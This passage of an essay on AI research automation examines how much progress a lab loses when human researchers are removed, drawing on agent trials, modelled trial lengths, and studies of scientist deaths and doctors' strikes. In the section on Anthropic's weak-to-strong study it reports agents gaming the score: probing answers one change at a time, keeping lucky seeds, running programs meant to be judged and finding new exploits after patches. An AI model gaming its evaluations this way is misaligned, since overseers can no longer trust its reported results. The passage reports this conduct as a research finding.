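The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, such as the reliance on hand-picked examples, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of their co-authors blame faulty reasoning or an early commitment that the agents couldn't escape. The AI reviewers may have made things worse by listing the most damaging objections among many minor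 ones. They were also too lenient, mostly giving weak rejections to papers that the experts rejected outright.

The last two failures were that the agents underused their resources and exceeded the page limit. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, although the instructions set a limit of nine.

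Kirgis and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and it did little better. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a dataset with real shifts, but again ran experiments too small to settle the question and contributed nothing new.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews, and the logs for one of the papers, so others can check. The objections are specific enough that bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections.

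How much people would have added is much less clear. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more computing power, and nobody gave a human team the same six days. The most useful extra arm would have been the same agents with a little human advice. A researcher who read the log on the first evening could have told the agent to use real data and start again, with about 100 hours left. According to the Redwood Research post, corrections like this, which take little human time, should help a lot, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test them.

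The researchers plan to repeat the trial with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't test Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. Outside researchers may therefore be testing weaker agents than a company could use in its own trial without humans.

### A problem with a score

Anthropic's trial of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one gave almost the opposite result. Agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a less even comparison than those figures suggest.

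The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days on the problem and could invent their own methods. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, compared with 800 for the agents. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the existing methods, so their result built partly on human work. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them use the test itself to choose between methods.

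People had chosen the problem, the two models, the data and the score. They had also tried hard to prevent cheating, without much success. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. When the task was to judge whether programs were correct, some agents ran the programs instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found new ones. In a removal ablation, retained staff could stop a run in which agents were cheating, but redesigning the test would go beyond their role.

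The 97% also came from small models. Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only the simplest way of getting the model to express a preference. Even so, a company would have needed people, or much better agents, to adapt the method before it could benefit.

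Part of the study comes closer to testing the removal of human researchers. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, loosely worded research direction and let another nine choose their own. The directed agents improved much faster and reached a higher final score. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. A short list of directions therefore helped, even on a problem with a clear score.

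By contrast, when Wen and colleagues gave more detailed guidance by prescribing a fixed sequence of steps (propose ideas, plan, write code, test and so on), the agents did worse than with no prescribed workflow, because they rushed into full experiments before checking whether an idea made sense. Wen and colleagues saw this in development runs and didn't validate it at full scale. If it holds, removing people from planning could help or hurt the research, depending on which part of planning they are removed from.

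### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), has a larger human comparison. Its agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tried each for about half an hour on a single processor.

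Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{k} c_b\right)^{1/k}, \qquad c_b = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{untrained}}{1 - \text{untrained}}$$

A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 25%, but one that closes 60%, 60% and 0% scores zero, so an agent can't win by improving on only some of them. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. The leading method for each of the ten failures still beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

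For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers never saw results and so couldn't revise their ideas. The agents could try a method, read its score and try again. Their figure for each failure is the best score from roughly 150 methods, so it is partly inflated by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher who saw such a result would presumably have changed something. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier companies might have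 had more time, resources and incentive to come up with better ideas.

Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. At those rates, one researcher's full eight hours would cost $1,200 and five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors that trained the models. The agents' many attempts are therefore arguably a fair advantage on an equal budget, but the comparison was unfair because people had no chance to use feedback.

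A second comparison comes closer than the first to testing the removal of humans. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea, which the agents had to implement and try to improve before they could abandon it. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. Everything else was the same, and the two groups reached similar scores. On these problems, removing people from the choice of direction seems to have lowered scores little, if at all.

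This conflicts with the earlier finding that directions helped. The difference could be due to the agents' newer model or to the literature survey they started from. Variety alone doesn't seem to explain it, because giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues also caution that the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help at all, since both groups had read the same literature. When they removed the survey in one run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agents may have been getting directions from published research that they would otherwise have needed from a colleague. A laboratory working on unpublished problems would have less published research to draw on.

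Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a company's real work. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data that would reduce all ten failures together in an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours the best version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

The removal loss has to be calculated from the progress made since the early version. If that version scored 30%, the gains were 35 and 42 points and the loss is 17%. If it scored 55%, the gains were 10 and 17 points and the loss is 41%. Comparing only the final scores gives a loss of 10% because it ignores the starting score. The two sides also had different tasks, since the agent worked directly on the audit score while Anthropic trained the released model for much more than these ten behaviours.

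### Where people still step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses company records to show how often people intervene in everyday work. In roughly the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers had also chosen and described the tasks, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

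The figure doesn't show how many of these tasks would have failed without help. Suppose people intervened in 60 of 100 successful tasks. The removal loss would be 60% if every intervention was essential, but zero if the agents would have recovered by themselves each time. Comparing tasks with and without interventions wouldn't reveal the actual loss, because people probably step in more on hard tasks.

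OpenAI could find out by choosing some of these tasks at random and forbidding human intervention in them. It already has an automatic system for judging success, and there are enough tasks of this length for a large trial. The result would cover only well-defined tasks that people had selected, but it would measure the removal loss in a working laboratory, and nobody seems to have published such a measurement.

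### Twelve weeks on a shared server

The longest trial lasted from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for posting and discussing preprints. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. People chose the topics, set the budgets and provided the hardware, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news article, the laboratories reported their own interventions, and nobody had fully verified those reports.

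The organisers compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints from the same months. Two AI judges, which didn't know who had written each paper, rated the agents' work about two points higher out of ten for rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings may be unreliable, because both judges read only the text, and all 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges tested in the same project failed a basic check using scrambled words.

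A comparison within one field, continual learning (how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones), was much less favorable to the agents. Only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, benchmark, phenomenon or similar contribution, compared with 90% of human papers, and 11% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76%. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, and nobody had filtered the agents' studies in the same way, so some of the gap would exist even if agents and people did equally good work on average.

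The agents often misread their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. The agent in the distribution-shift project made a similar mistake when it concluded from a few failed attempts that no detector could work. The alphaXiv agents were better at catching errors when they ran the code. One of them turned 156 major criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data, and 77 overturned a study's main conclusion.

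Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, also had agents choose the question. All five runs produced a complete paper with no human research input, and outside AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the standard of a workshop, which is usually easier to get into than a main conference. But people still set the general area in advance. During 13 earlier development runs, changes to the one or two sentences describing that area coincided with large shifts in what the agents studied.

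### Why a clear score helps so much

The shadow evaluations and the ten-failure study both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone doesn't explain why one set of agents failed and the other succeeded. The main difference seems to be that the successful agents had a score to work towards.

A score lets agents replace judgement with a large number of attempts. Suppose only 2% of an agent's ideas are any good. If it tries 150 and a reliable test identifies the good ones, the chance of finding at least one is

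$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

Without a test, an agent that picks one of its ideas at random has a 2% chance of picking a good one. Its 150 ideas would typically include three good ones. A mediocre reviewer who accepts all three, along with one in ten of the bad ideas, would approve about 18 ideas, of which only one in six would be good.

Reviewers in the shadow evaluations could tell the agents that a paper was weak, but not whether a particular change would make it strong. The agents couldn't try 150 papers and keep the best, so they had to decide early which approach deserved several days of work, and when to give it up.

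*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that decisions like these can't come from the score an agent is trying to raise, and that without an outside source of direction, agents settle into small refinements of what already works. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching records of telecom faults, found a similar preference for local improvements over changes to the overall design. It doesn't claim that this holds for agents in general. A person also built the study's data, code and evaluation beforehand, and was responsible for monitoring and stopping the agents.

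Much of the human contribution to scored research is deciding what to measure before the agents start. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its agents improved on the best published human results for 80.4% of the problems they attempted, by an average of 25.2%. Those problems came with a published result and a way to compare against it. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

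The effect on a whole laboratory therefore depends heavily on how much of its progress comes from problems with clear scores, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Suppose that without people, agents make as much progress as before on scored problems but 90% less on open ones. The laboratory would then pass Cotra's 25% test only if open problems accounted for less than about 28% of its progress. This calculation treats the two kinds of work as separate, but scored problems often come out of open ones, so the loss would probably grow as the laboratory ran out of problems that people had already defined.

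Agents could also try to design the scores, but a bad score may be hard to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks where neither people nor agents can reliably spot errors, so automated work can look convincing and still be badly wrong. On such tasks, an unstaffed arm might appear to match the staffed baseline only because nobody could detect the difference in quality.

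Chen and colleagues removed people from different things in their two comparisons, so the table lists each in its own row. OpenAI's figure comes from ordinary work, not a trial.

| Source | What agents did without people | What people supplied | Baseline | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Everything after the research question | Questions, budgets, reviewing tools, three interventions | Conference standard, applied by authors of the original papers | Six days | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejected |
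| Wen and colleagues | Devised and tested methods | Problem, data, score, existing methods, broad directions | Two researchers for seven days | Five days (800 agent-hours) | 97% of the gap recovered, against 23% |
| Chen and colleagues, best methods | Devised and tested methods | Benchmarks and rules | 30 ideas from 28 researchers, with no chance to revise | Up to 48 hours | Agents ahead on all seven failures |
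| Chen and colleagues, directions | Chose their own starting direction | Benchmarks and rules | 30 runs that started from a human idea | Up to 48 hours | Similar scores |
| OpenAI | Parts of research tasks | Tasks, priorities, help when needed | None | Tasks of four to eight human hours | Over half of successful tasks involved an intervention |
| alphaXiv trial, as Maier describes it | Everything after the topic | Topics, hardware, budgets | 202 human preprints and 166 conference papers | Twelve weeks | Higher ratings for rigour, lower for novelty, far fewer new methods |
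| Fujimura | Everything, including the question | General research area and instructions | None | Five complete runs | At or near workshop level, according to AI reviewers |

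## Why short trials miss slow contributions

Most of these trials lasted less than a week, and the longest lasted twelve weeks. A trial that short could badly underestimate what a laboratory would lose by removing its researchers, because much of their work goes on helping after they stop. Suppose a researcher finds test questions in the training data and removes them. The agents can rely on the cleaned data for months. If she leaves the next morning, nothing gets worse until more test questions leak in and nobody catches them.

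Through work like this, people build up a stock that later research draws on. They keep adding to it in the staffed baseline, while the agents in the unstaffed arm rely on what was there when the trial began. Because both arms start with the same stock, they are almost equally productive at first, however much the research depends on people in the long run.

### What researchers leave behind

| What people leave | How agents benefit from it | Why the benefit fades |
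|---|---|---|
| Vetted ideas | They work through the list | They use the ideas up |
| Research direction | They keep pursuing a sensible goal | New results make the goal out of date |
| Trusted tests | They can tell an improvement from noise | Models saturate the tests, or agents find ways to exploit them |
| Readable code | They can change it without breaking it | Hasty changes make it harder to follow |
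| Corrected errors | They build on results that are right | New errors accumulate |
| Trained colleagues | They get good advice from the people who remain | Those people leave or lose touch with the work |

The last row matters mainly when a trial withdraws only some of the researchers. If everyone leaves, the nearest equivalent is the instructions and notes people have written for the agents.

Some human work leaves almost nothing that the agents can keep using once the person is gone. If a researcher restarts crashed runs every evening, the effect of removing her will show on the first night. Other contributions take months to have their full effect. If a senior researcher cancels a hopeless project in March, she saves the computing power it would have used until September, and a trial that ended in April would miss most of that saving.

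The amount of earlier human work that agents can use also depends on how far along the project is when the trial begins. The agents in the six-day shadow evaluations started from a single research question, so they had little to work with except published research and public code. A team in the middle of a two-year programme would leave its agents much more material.

### How much a short trial misses

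A simple model shows how large the error could be. Let the staffed baseline make one unit of progress a week, and let L be the removal loss in the long run, once the stock has gone. Suppose that each week a fixed fraction of the remaining stock, roughly 1/s, loses its value. After t weeks a fraction $e^{-t/s}$ of the stock is left, and the loss at that moment is

$$\ell(t) = L\left(1 - e^{-t/s}\right)$$

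The time constant s is the number of weeks after which 63% of the eventual loss has appeared. But a trial compares the total progress that each arm makes, so what it measures is the average loss over its whole length T:

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \ell(t)\,dt = L\left[1 - \frac{s}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/s}\right)\right]$$

The table uses invented values for the long-run loss (60%) and the time constant (12 weeks). Nobody seems to have measured either one for AI research.

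| Length of trial | Loss on the last day | Loss the trial measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 5% |
| 12 weeks | 38% | 22% |
| 26 weeks | 53% | 35% |
| 52 weeks | 59% | 46% |

After a 12-week trial, the company would conclude that it had passed Cotra's 25% test, although it would lose 60% of its progress if its researchers stayed away. The measured loss doesn't reach 25% until the fifteenth week. Running more projects wouldn't help, because it would only measure the short-term loss more precisely. Even the year-long trial measures a loss well below 60%, because it includes the early weeks when the agents were still drawing on the stock.

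The total from a single trial also can't distinguish a small loss that appears quickly from a large one that appears slowly. A 12-week trial would measure the same 22% if the long-run loss were 32% with a time constant of 4 weeks, or 100% with a time constant of 23 weeks. The laboratory is fairly close to full automation in the first case, but in the second it hasn't reached adequacy, because its agents would eventually stop making any progress.

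Cotra guesses in Planned Obsolescence that progress would stop "within weeks", which amounts to a long-run loss of 100% with a short time constant. If the time constant were three weeks, a six-day trial would measure a loss of 13%, so a small loss over six days would be very weak evidence against her guess. A 12-week trial would measure a loss of about 75%, which would be strong evidence that the laboratory could not run itself.

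A real laboratory has several stocks, and they run down at different speeds. Suppose the 60% loss is the sum of three parts: 10 points from missing day-to-day corrections, with a time constant of one week; 20 points from missing ideas, with a time constant of 12 weeks; and 30 points from outdated tests and deteriorating code, with a time constant of one year. A 12-week trial would then measure an average loss of 20%, and almost half of that would come from the missing corrections, although they are the smallest part in the long run. A company that used this trial to decide whom to keep would probably keep the wrong people.

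### When a backlog runs out

The loss may also arrive all at once. Suppose that researchers have left a list of 120 good ideas and that the agents test ten a week. In the staffed baseline, people add ten new ideas a week, so the list never gets shorter. In the unstaffed arm it lasts for exactly 12 weeks, during which the two arms make the same progress. If the loss then jumps to 60%, the measured loss for any trial longer than 12 weeks is

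$$60\% \times \left(1 - \frac{12}{T}\right)$$

The unstaffed arm's shortfall is zero at 12 weeks, 30% at 24 weeks and 46% at a year. The year-long trial gives almost the same result as it did under gradual decay, but the 12-week trial is far more misleading. The experimenters also get no warning, because the weekly figures show no shortfall until the list is empty, whereas under gradual decay they would see the unstaffed arm falling further behind each week.

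The agents might get through the list faster without people. Suppose they test 20 ideas a week, using computing power that the staffed baseline leaves idle while it waits for decisions, but can't come up with useful ideas of their own. After six weeks they have tested all 120 ideas on the list and the baseline has tested 60. The removal loss is −100%, so the laboratory seems to have reached supremacy even though it is below adequacy. After 12 weeks both arms have tested 120 ideas and the loss is zero. After 24 weeks the loss is 50%, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

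With a real list of ideas, the decline would be more gradual. Researchers usually put their best ideas at the top, so the agents' results would start to worsen well before the twelfth week. The agents would also have at least some usable ideas of their own, which would make the list last longer and reduce the loss after it ran out.

### When a short trial makes the loss look too large

A short trial can also overstate how much the research depends on people. In the first days without them, agents may run into obstacles that have little to do with research. A large training job may need an employee to click "approve", a password may expire, or a script may pause for a confirmation that never comes. Agents may lose two days of work to planned maintenance that their team used to hear about over lunch. A company that intended to run the research without people would find and fix most of these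 problems within a few weeks.

Suppose this disruption costs half of the unstaffed arm's progress at first, then fades with a time constant of two weeks. The table adds it to the gradual loss from the first model, for a laboratory with a long-run loss of 60% and for one with a long-run loss of 10%. (The numbers are again assumptions, and adding the two losses is a simplification.)

| Length of trial | Measured loss if the long-run loss is 60% | Measured loss if the long-run loss is 10% |
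|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 36% | 32% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 12% |
| 52 weeks | 48% | 10% |

These laboratories get nearly the same results in a two-week trial, and both fail the 25% test, although one of them should pass easily. In the 12-week trial the first laboratory fails, as it should, but only because the early disruption makes up for some of the loss that hasn't appeared yet. If the company had fixed the permissions beforehand, the laboratory would have passed.

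A short trial gives a lower limit on the loss from removing human researchers only if the agents have had a chance to practise working alone.

### When star scientists die

Nobody has tested this model on an AI laboratory, but researchers have studied what happens when people suddenly leave other kinds of work. Deaths are useful for this because their timing doesn't usually depend on how a project is going. A scientist might retire, however, because her field has run out of good problems, and the field's later decline would then be weak evidence of her contribution.

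*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. It followed 5,267 of their co-authors at American medical schools and compared nearly all of them with similar researchers whose leading co-author had not died. It counted each co-author's papers, giving more weight to those in more frequently cited journals.

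The co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% on average. The fall grew every year, with no sign of recovery, but became statistically significant only three or four years after the death. The effect may have begun earlier, since it might have been too small to detect at first. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it takes time to use up a star's last ideas. They also note that American medical research grants typically run three to five years, so a co-author might not feel the loss until the next application.

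On average, more than nine years had passed since the co-authors' last paper with the star, so most had not lost help on a current project. Their output fell even when Azoulay and colleagues excluded papers written with the star. It fell more for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's, but no more for those at the star's institution. This pattern fits a loss of ideas better than a loss of labour or access to funding, although the study couldn't rule out every form of influence, such as help with journal editors.

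Some slow effects of losing a leading researcher are good for the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They seemed reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

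Something similar could happen in a laboratory whose senior researchers are attached to an approach that no longer works. Agents without those researchers might eventually try something better, and a short trial would miss this gain just as it misses slow losses. But the agents would have to find the new direction themselves, whereas the star's field could draw on human outsiders.

### When inventors lose a partner

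Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, used a similar method with American patent and tax records. They matched each of 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger with a living inventor who was born in the same year and had applied for the same number of patents. They compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of the dead inventors with 13,350 who had shared one with a living match. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' collaborators earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent count was 15% lower.

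Here too the gap opened gradually, but Jaravel and colleagues suggest a different reason. An inventor's chance of success may fall as soon as her partner dies, but inventing something and filing the patent typically takes more than a year, so the patents filed in the first year mostly come from work the two did together. The measured gap is therefore small in that year, even if the real drop in productivity is largest then. Consistent with this explanation, the decline was much less gradual in technologies where patents come quickly, though it lasted just as clearly.

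A trial can miss a loss because productivity falls slowly as a stock runs down, or because productivity falls at once but the effect takes time to show in the results. An AI laboratory could easily have both problems. If every result takes four weeks to go from idea to measurement, everything the unstaffed arm finishes in the first four weeks comes from projects that people started. With a long-run loss of 60% and a time constant of 12 weeks, as before, this delay reduces the measured loss in a 12-week trial from 22% to 11%. A trial can avoid the delay by beginning with new projects instead of withdrawing people from work in progress.

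The inventors also seemed to have lost experience built up by working with their partner, which no list of ideas could replace and which takes years to rebuild with someone else. The decline was much smaller when Jaravel and colleagues excluded patents filed with the dead partner, and it came mainly from close-knit teams. Colleagues at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor don't explain it.

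### When doctors go on strike

A strike removes many people at once, so it is more like a removal ablation than a single death is. *Doctors' strikes and mortality* (Cunningham, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) reviewed seven articles on five doctors' strikes that lasted between nine days and seventeen weeks. In all seven articles, deaths stayed level or fell.

The 1976 doctors' strike in Los Angeles County shows one way a short trial can miss slow contributions. For five weeks, about half of the county's doctors treated only emergencies. As Cunningham and colleagues recount, weekly deaths fell from 21 per 100,000 people in the first week to 13 in the sixth, which was below the average for the previous five years. They rose sharply once non-urgent surgery resumed. In the two weeks after the strike, 90 more people died in connection with surgery than in the same two weeks of 1975. Surgery carries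 an immediate risk, while its benefits often come later. Stopping it for five weeks therefore removes the risk at once, but most of the harm from missed operations would appear after a five-week study had ended.

Researchers also do work that slows progress now but helps later, such as repeating experiments, tidying code and writing documentation. Suppose the staffed baseline uses a tenth of its computing power to recheck old experiments, and the agents working without researchers skip these checks. The agents can then run 11% more new experiments. If progress rises in proportion, the loss measured in the 12-week example falls from 22% to about 13%. The company might mistake this for greater efficiency, even though the errors that the checks would have caught are still in the results.

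The other strikes were weaker tests than they appear. In Jerusalem in 1983, 8,000 of 11,000 doctors refused to treat patients inside hospitals for seventeen weeks. There were six fewer deaths than in the same weeks of the previous year, and seven more in the ten weeks afterwards. But many of the strikers treated emergencies for a fee at separate aid stations, which would count as a serious leak in a removal ablation. In Spain, junior doctors struck on nine separate days while more experienced doctors covered for them. The gaps between strike days also let people catch up, so the stock never had time to run down. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that none of the strikes tested a prolonged and complete lack of care.

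A larger review, *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar result with more uncertainty. It covers 17 studies of strikes by doctors, nurses and other health workers, which lasted a median of 18 days. In the 14 studies of hospital deaths, the risk of dying was 9% lower during strikes, but the confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 31% higher. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Longer strikes did not have significantly higher death rates. This is only weak evidence against the idea that harm builds up slowly, because there were so few studies and the hospitals and emergency plans differed so much.

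Deaths are also rare, so they may be a poor measure of worse care. But *The impact of strike action on patient morbidity* (Essex, Milligan and colleagues, 2022) covers 15 studies of other outcomes, such as control of high blood pressure, in strikes lasting 13 to 118 days. Most of the studies found neutral or mixed effects.

One study in the larger review did find immediate harm, with in-hospital deaths rising by 18.3% across 50 nurses' strikes in New York State. Nurses watch patients hour by hour, so their absence might well show sooner than that of a surgeon whose operations can wait. Two other American nurses' strikes in the review had no significant effect on deaths, but one hospital had hired replacements and the other had prepared in advance. These results are consistent with early disruption depending partly on preparation.

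The review also includes a case where a raw count of outcomes is misleading. During a two-week strike at a hospital in Mombasa, Kenya, deaths fell by 37.5% but attendance fell by 67.2%, so deaths per patient nearly doubled. Similarly, an unstaffed arm that stopped attempting hard projects could have fewer failures while doing worse on the projects it did attempt.

### A short and a long absence in South Korea

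More than 90% of South Korea's junior doctors resigned in February 2024 to protest a plan to train more doctors. *The association of nationwide trainee doctor mass resignations in South Korea* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) studied one hospital that lost 67 of its 68 residents and all 16 interns. Over the next six months, the hospital admitted about nine fewer patients a day than expected, and its spending on inpatients fell by about 40%. Deaths per admission did not change significantly. The hospital had kept about two-thirds of its doctors and probably postponed less urgent cases.

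The same resignations also affected research. Yoo, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Korea's 2024 reduction in medical research output amid physician residents' resignation*, report that the country's medical publications fell by 12% in 2024, while publications rose by 3% in the natural sciences and 5% in engineering. Professors had to take over the junior doctors' clinical work, which left them little time for research. A similar protest in 2020 lasted only a month and had minimal effect on publications.

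Arithmetic explains much of the difference between the long and short absences. If the 12% fall built up over about ten months, each month of absence reduced the year's papers by about 1.2%. A one-month loss of that size would not be noticeable in an annual count that had fallen by 2.6% the year before without any strike. Cuts to research funding probably also contributed to the fall in 2024, as Yoo and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison therefore shows that an annual count can fail to reveal the effect of a short absence, but it doesn't show that the monthly loss grew with time.

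### What carries over to AI agents

The two studies of deaths give good reason to expect a delay between removing people and seeing the full effect, but much less guidance on how long the delay would be. Academic life scientists work on grants that last for years, and inventors typically need more than a year to produce a patent. But at the pace of the agents that Chen and colleagues set to work on alignment failures, a backlog of 120 ideas would last about 38 hours. Large training runs still take weeks, though, and a sensible research direction may stay useful for months however fast the agents work.

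The size of the effects doesn't carry over either. A scientist whose co-author dies still has other colleagues and can look for a new co-author. A removal ablation takes away everyone who might have filled the gap, so the loss could be far larger than 8% or 15%. But the loss could also be smaller, because agents may keep more of what people knew. Azoulay and colleagues point out that new scientific techniques often remain partly unwritten until long after their discovery, and that unwritten knowledge is lost when a scientist dies. Researchers who work through agents put many of their instructions and corrections in writing, and every copy of an agent can read them. Those notes would still go out of date and would contain only what someone had thought to write down.

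Strikes raise a further problem, because everyone expects the strikers to return. A hospital can postpone hip replacements and let the queue grow until they do. Similarly, agents that know a trial ends after 12 weeks could leave the hardest decisions for the researchers to make in week 13. The agents' progress during the trial would then look better than if the researchers were never coming back.

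Finally, the unstaffed arm would still benefit from people outside the company. Its agents could read new papers from universities and other laboratories and use software that people elsewhere maintain, so part of the stock would keep growing even if the trial lasted for years. The removal loss would measure what one company loses without its own researchers, which could be much less than what the field would lose if every laboratory removed its researchers.

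## How long a trial must run

A trial must continue past the point where the work people did beforehand stops helping the agents. The experimenters can use the company's records to estimate when that will happen before anyone leaves. They list the slow-acting contributions, estimate how long each will keep helping, and add at least one full research cycle, the time from a new idea to a result that others can rely on. Without the extra cycle, the trial would end just as the agents began to depend on their own ideas.

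### Estimating the delays

The table does this for an invented laboratory.

| Contribution | What the records show | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | Time between an error entering the code and someone finding it | 10 weeks |
| Vetted ideas | Untested ideas on the list, divided by the number tested each week | 12 weeks |
| Research direction | Time between past changes to a project's goals | 16 weeks |
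| Trusted tests | Time before earlier tests saturated or someone found an exploit | 20 weeks |
| Readable code | Time before neglected code began to slow down changes | 30 weeks |

If a research cycle takes 8 weeks, a trial that covers only the loss of human ideas needs 20 weeks, and one that covers everything in the table needs 38. If the experimenters choose 20, they should say that the result mostly leaves out the effect of deteriorating code. All these records come from a staffed laboratory, and agents working alone may use up the stock of ideas faster. Counting the ideas left each week would be one way to check the estimates during the trial.

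The length of the cycle can matter more than the backlog. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five researchers who had worked at leading AI companies. One guessed that an eight-month project they had worked on would have taken three or four weeks if the company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. After a 12-week backlog ran out, the trial would have to continue until about week 47 if a project took eight months, or week 16 if it took four weeks. Most interviewees thought the time needed to run experiments would limit any speed-up, so I would plan for well over 16 weeks.

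No practical trial is long enough to cover the rarest contributions. Anthropic says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, with mostly incremental progress in between. If a laboratory's researchers had one such idea every four years on average, a year-long trial would have a 22% chance of including one.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The first answer is limited evidence that the researchers consider many of their colleagues dispensable, because it has the same weakness as a three-month trial. The team would still benefit from the absent colleagues' earlier work for much of that time, so losing them permanently could do far more harm.

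### The final rate and the average

Suppose again that the loss builds up gradually with a time constant of 12 weeks. The loss at a given moment reaches 80% of its long-run value when

$$1 - e^{-t/12} = 0.8, \qquad t = 12\ln 5 \approx 19 \text{ weeks}$$

The average loss over the whole trial takes much longer to get there:

$$1 - \frac{12}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/12}\right) = 0.8, \qquad T \approx 60 \text{ weeks}$$

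The average lags because it always includes the early weeks. For any other time constant, the two lengths are about 1.6 and 5 times that constant.

Experimenters should therefore report how the loss changed during the trial as well as its average. With a long-run loss of 60%, a 24-week trial would give these results:

| Period | Removal loss |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1–8 | 16% |
| Weeks 9–16 | 38% |
| Weeks 17–24 | 48% |
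| Whole trial | 34% |

The loss rises by 21 points (before rounding) and then by 11, so the second increase is about half the first. If that pattern continued, the loss would level off at 60%. But an error of three points in the last period would move this projection to 50% or 78%, and a backlog that ran out suddenly in week 25 would make it useless. The last period's loss of 48% is a safer figure to publish.

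Measuring the rate takes more data than measuring the average. If weekly results were independent, an estimate from the last four weeks of a 24-week trial would have a margin of error about 2.4 times as wide as one from all 24 weeks. Projects that produce a single result at the end have no weekly rate, so the experimenters can start a new batch of them in both arms every month. Agents in the fifth batch would work with notes, code and tests that no person had touched for four months, so comparing the batches would show how the loss grows.

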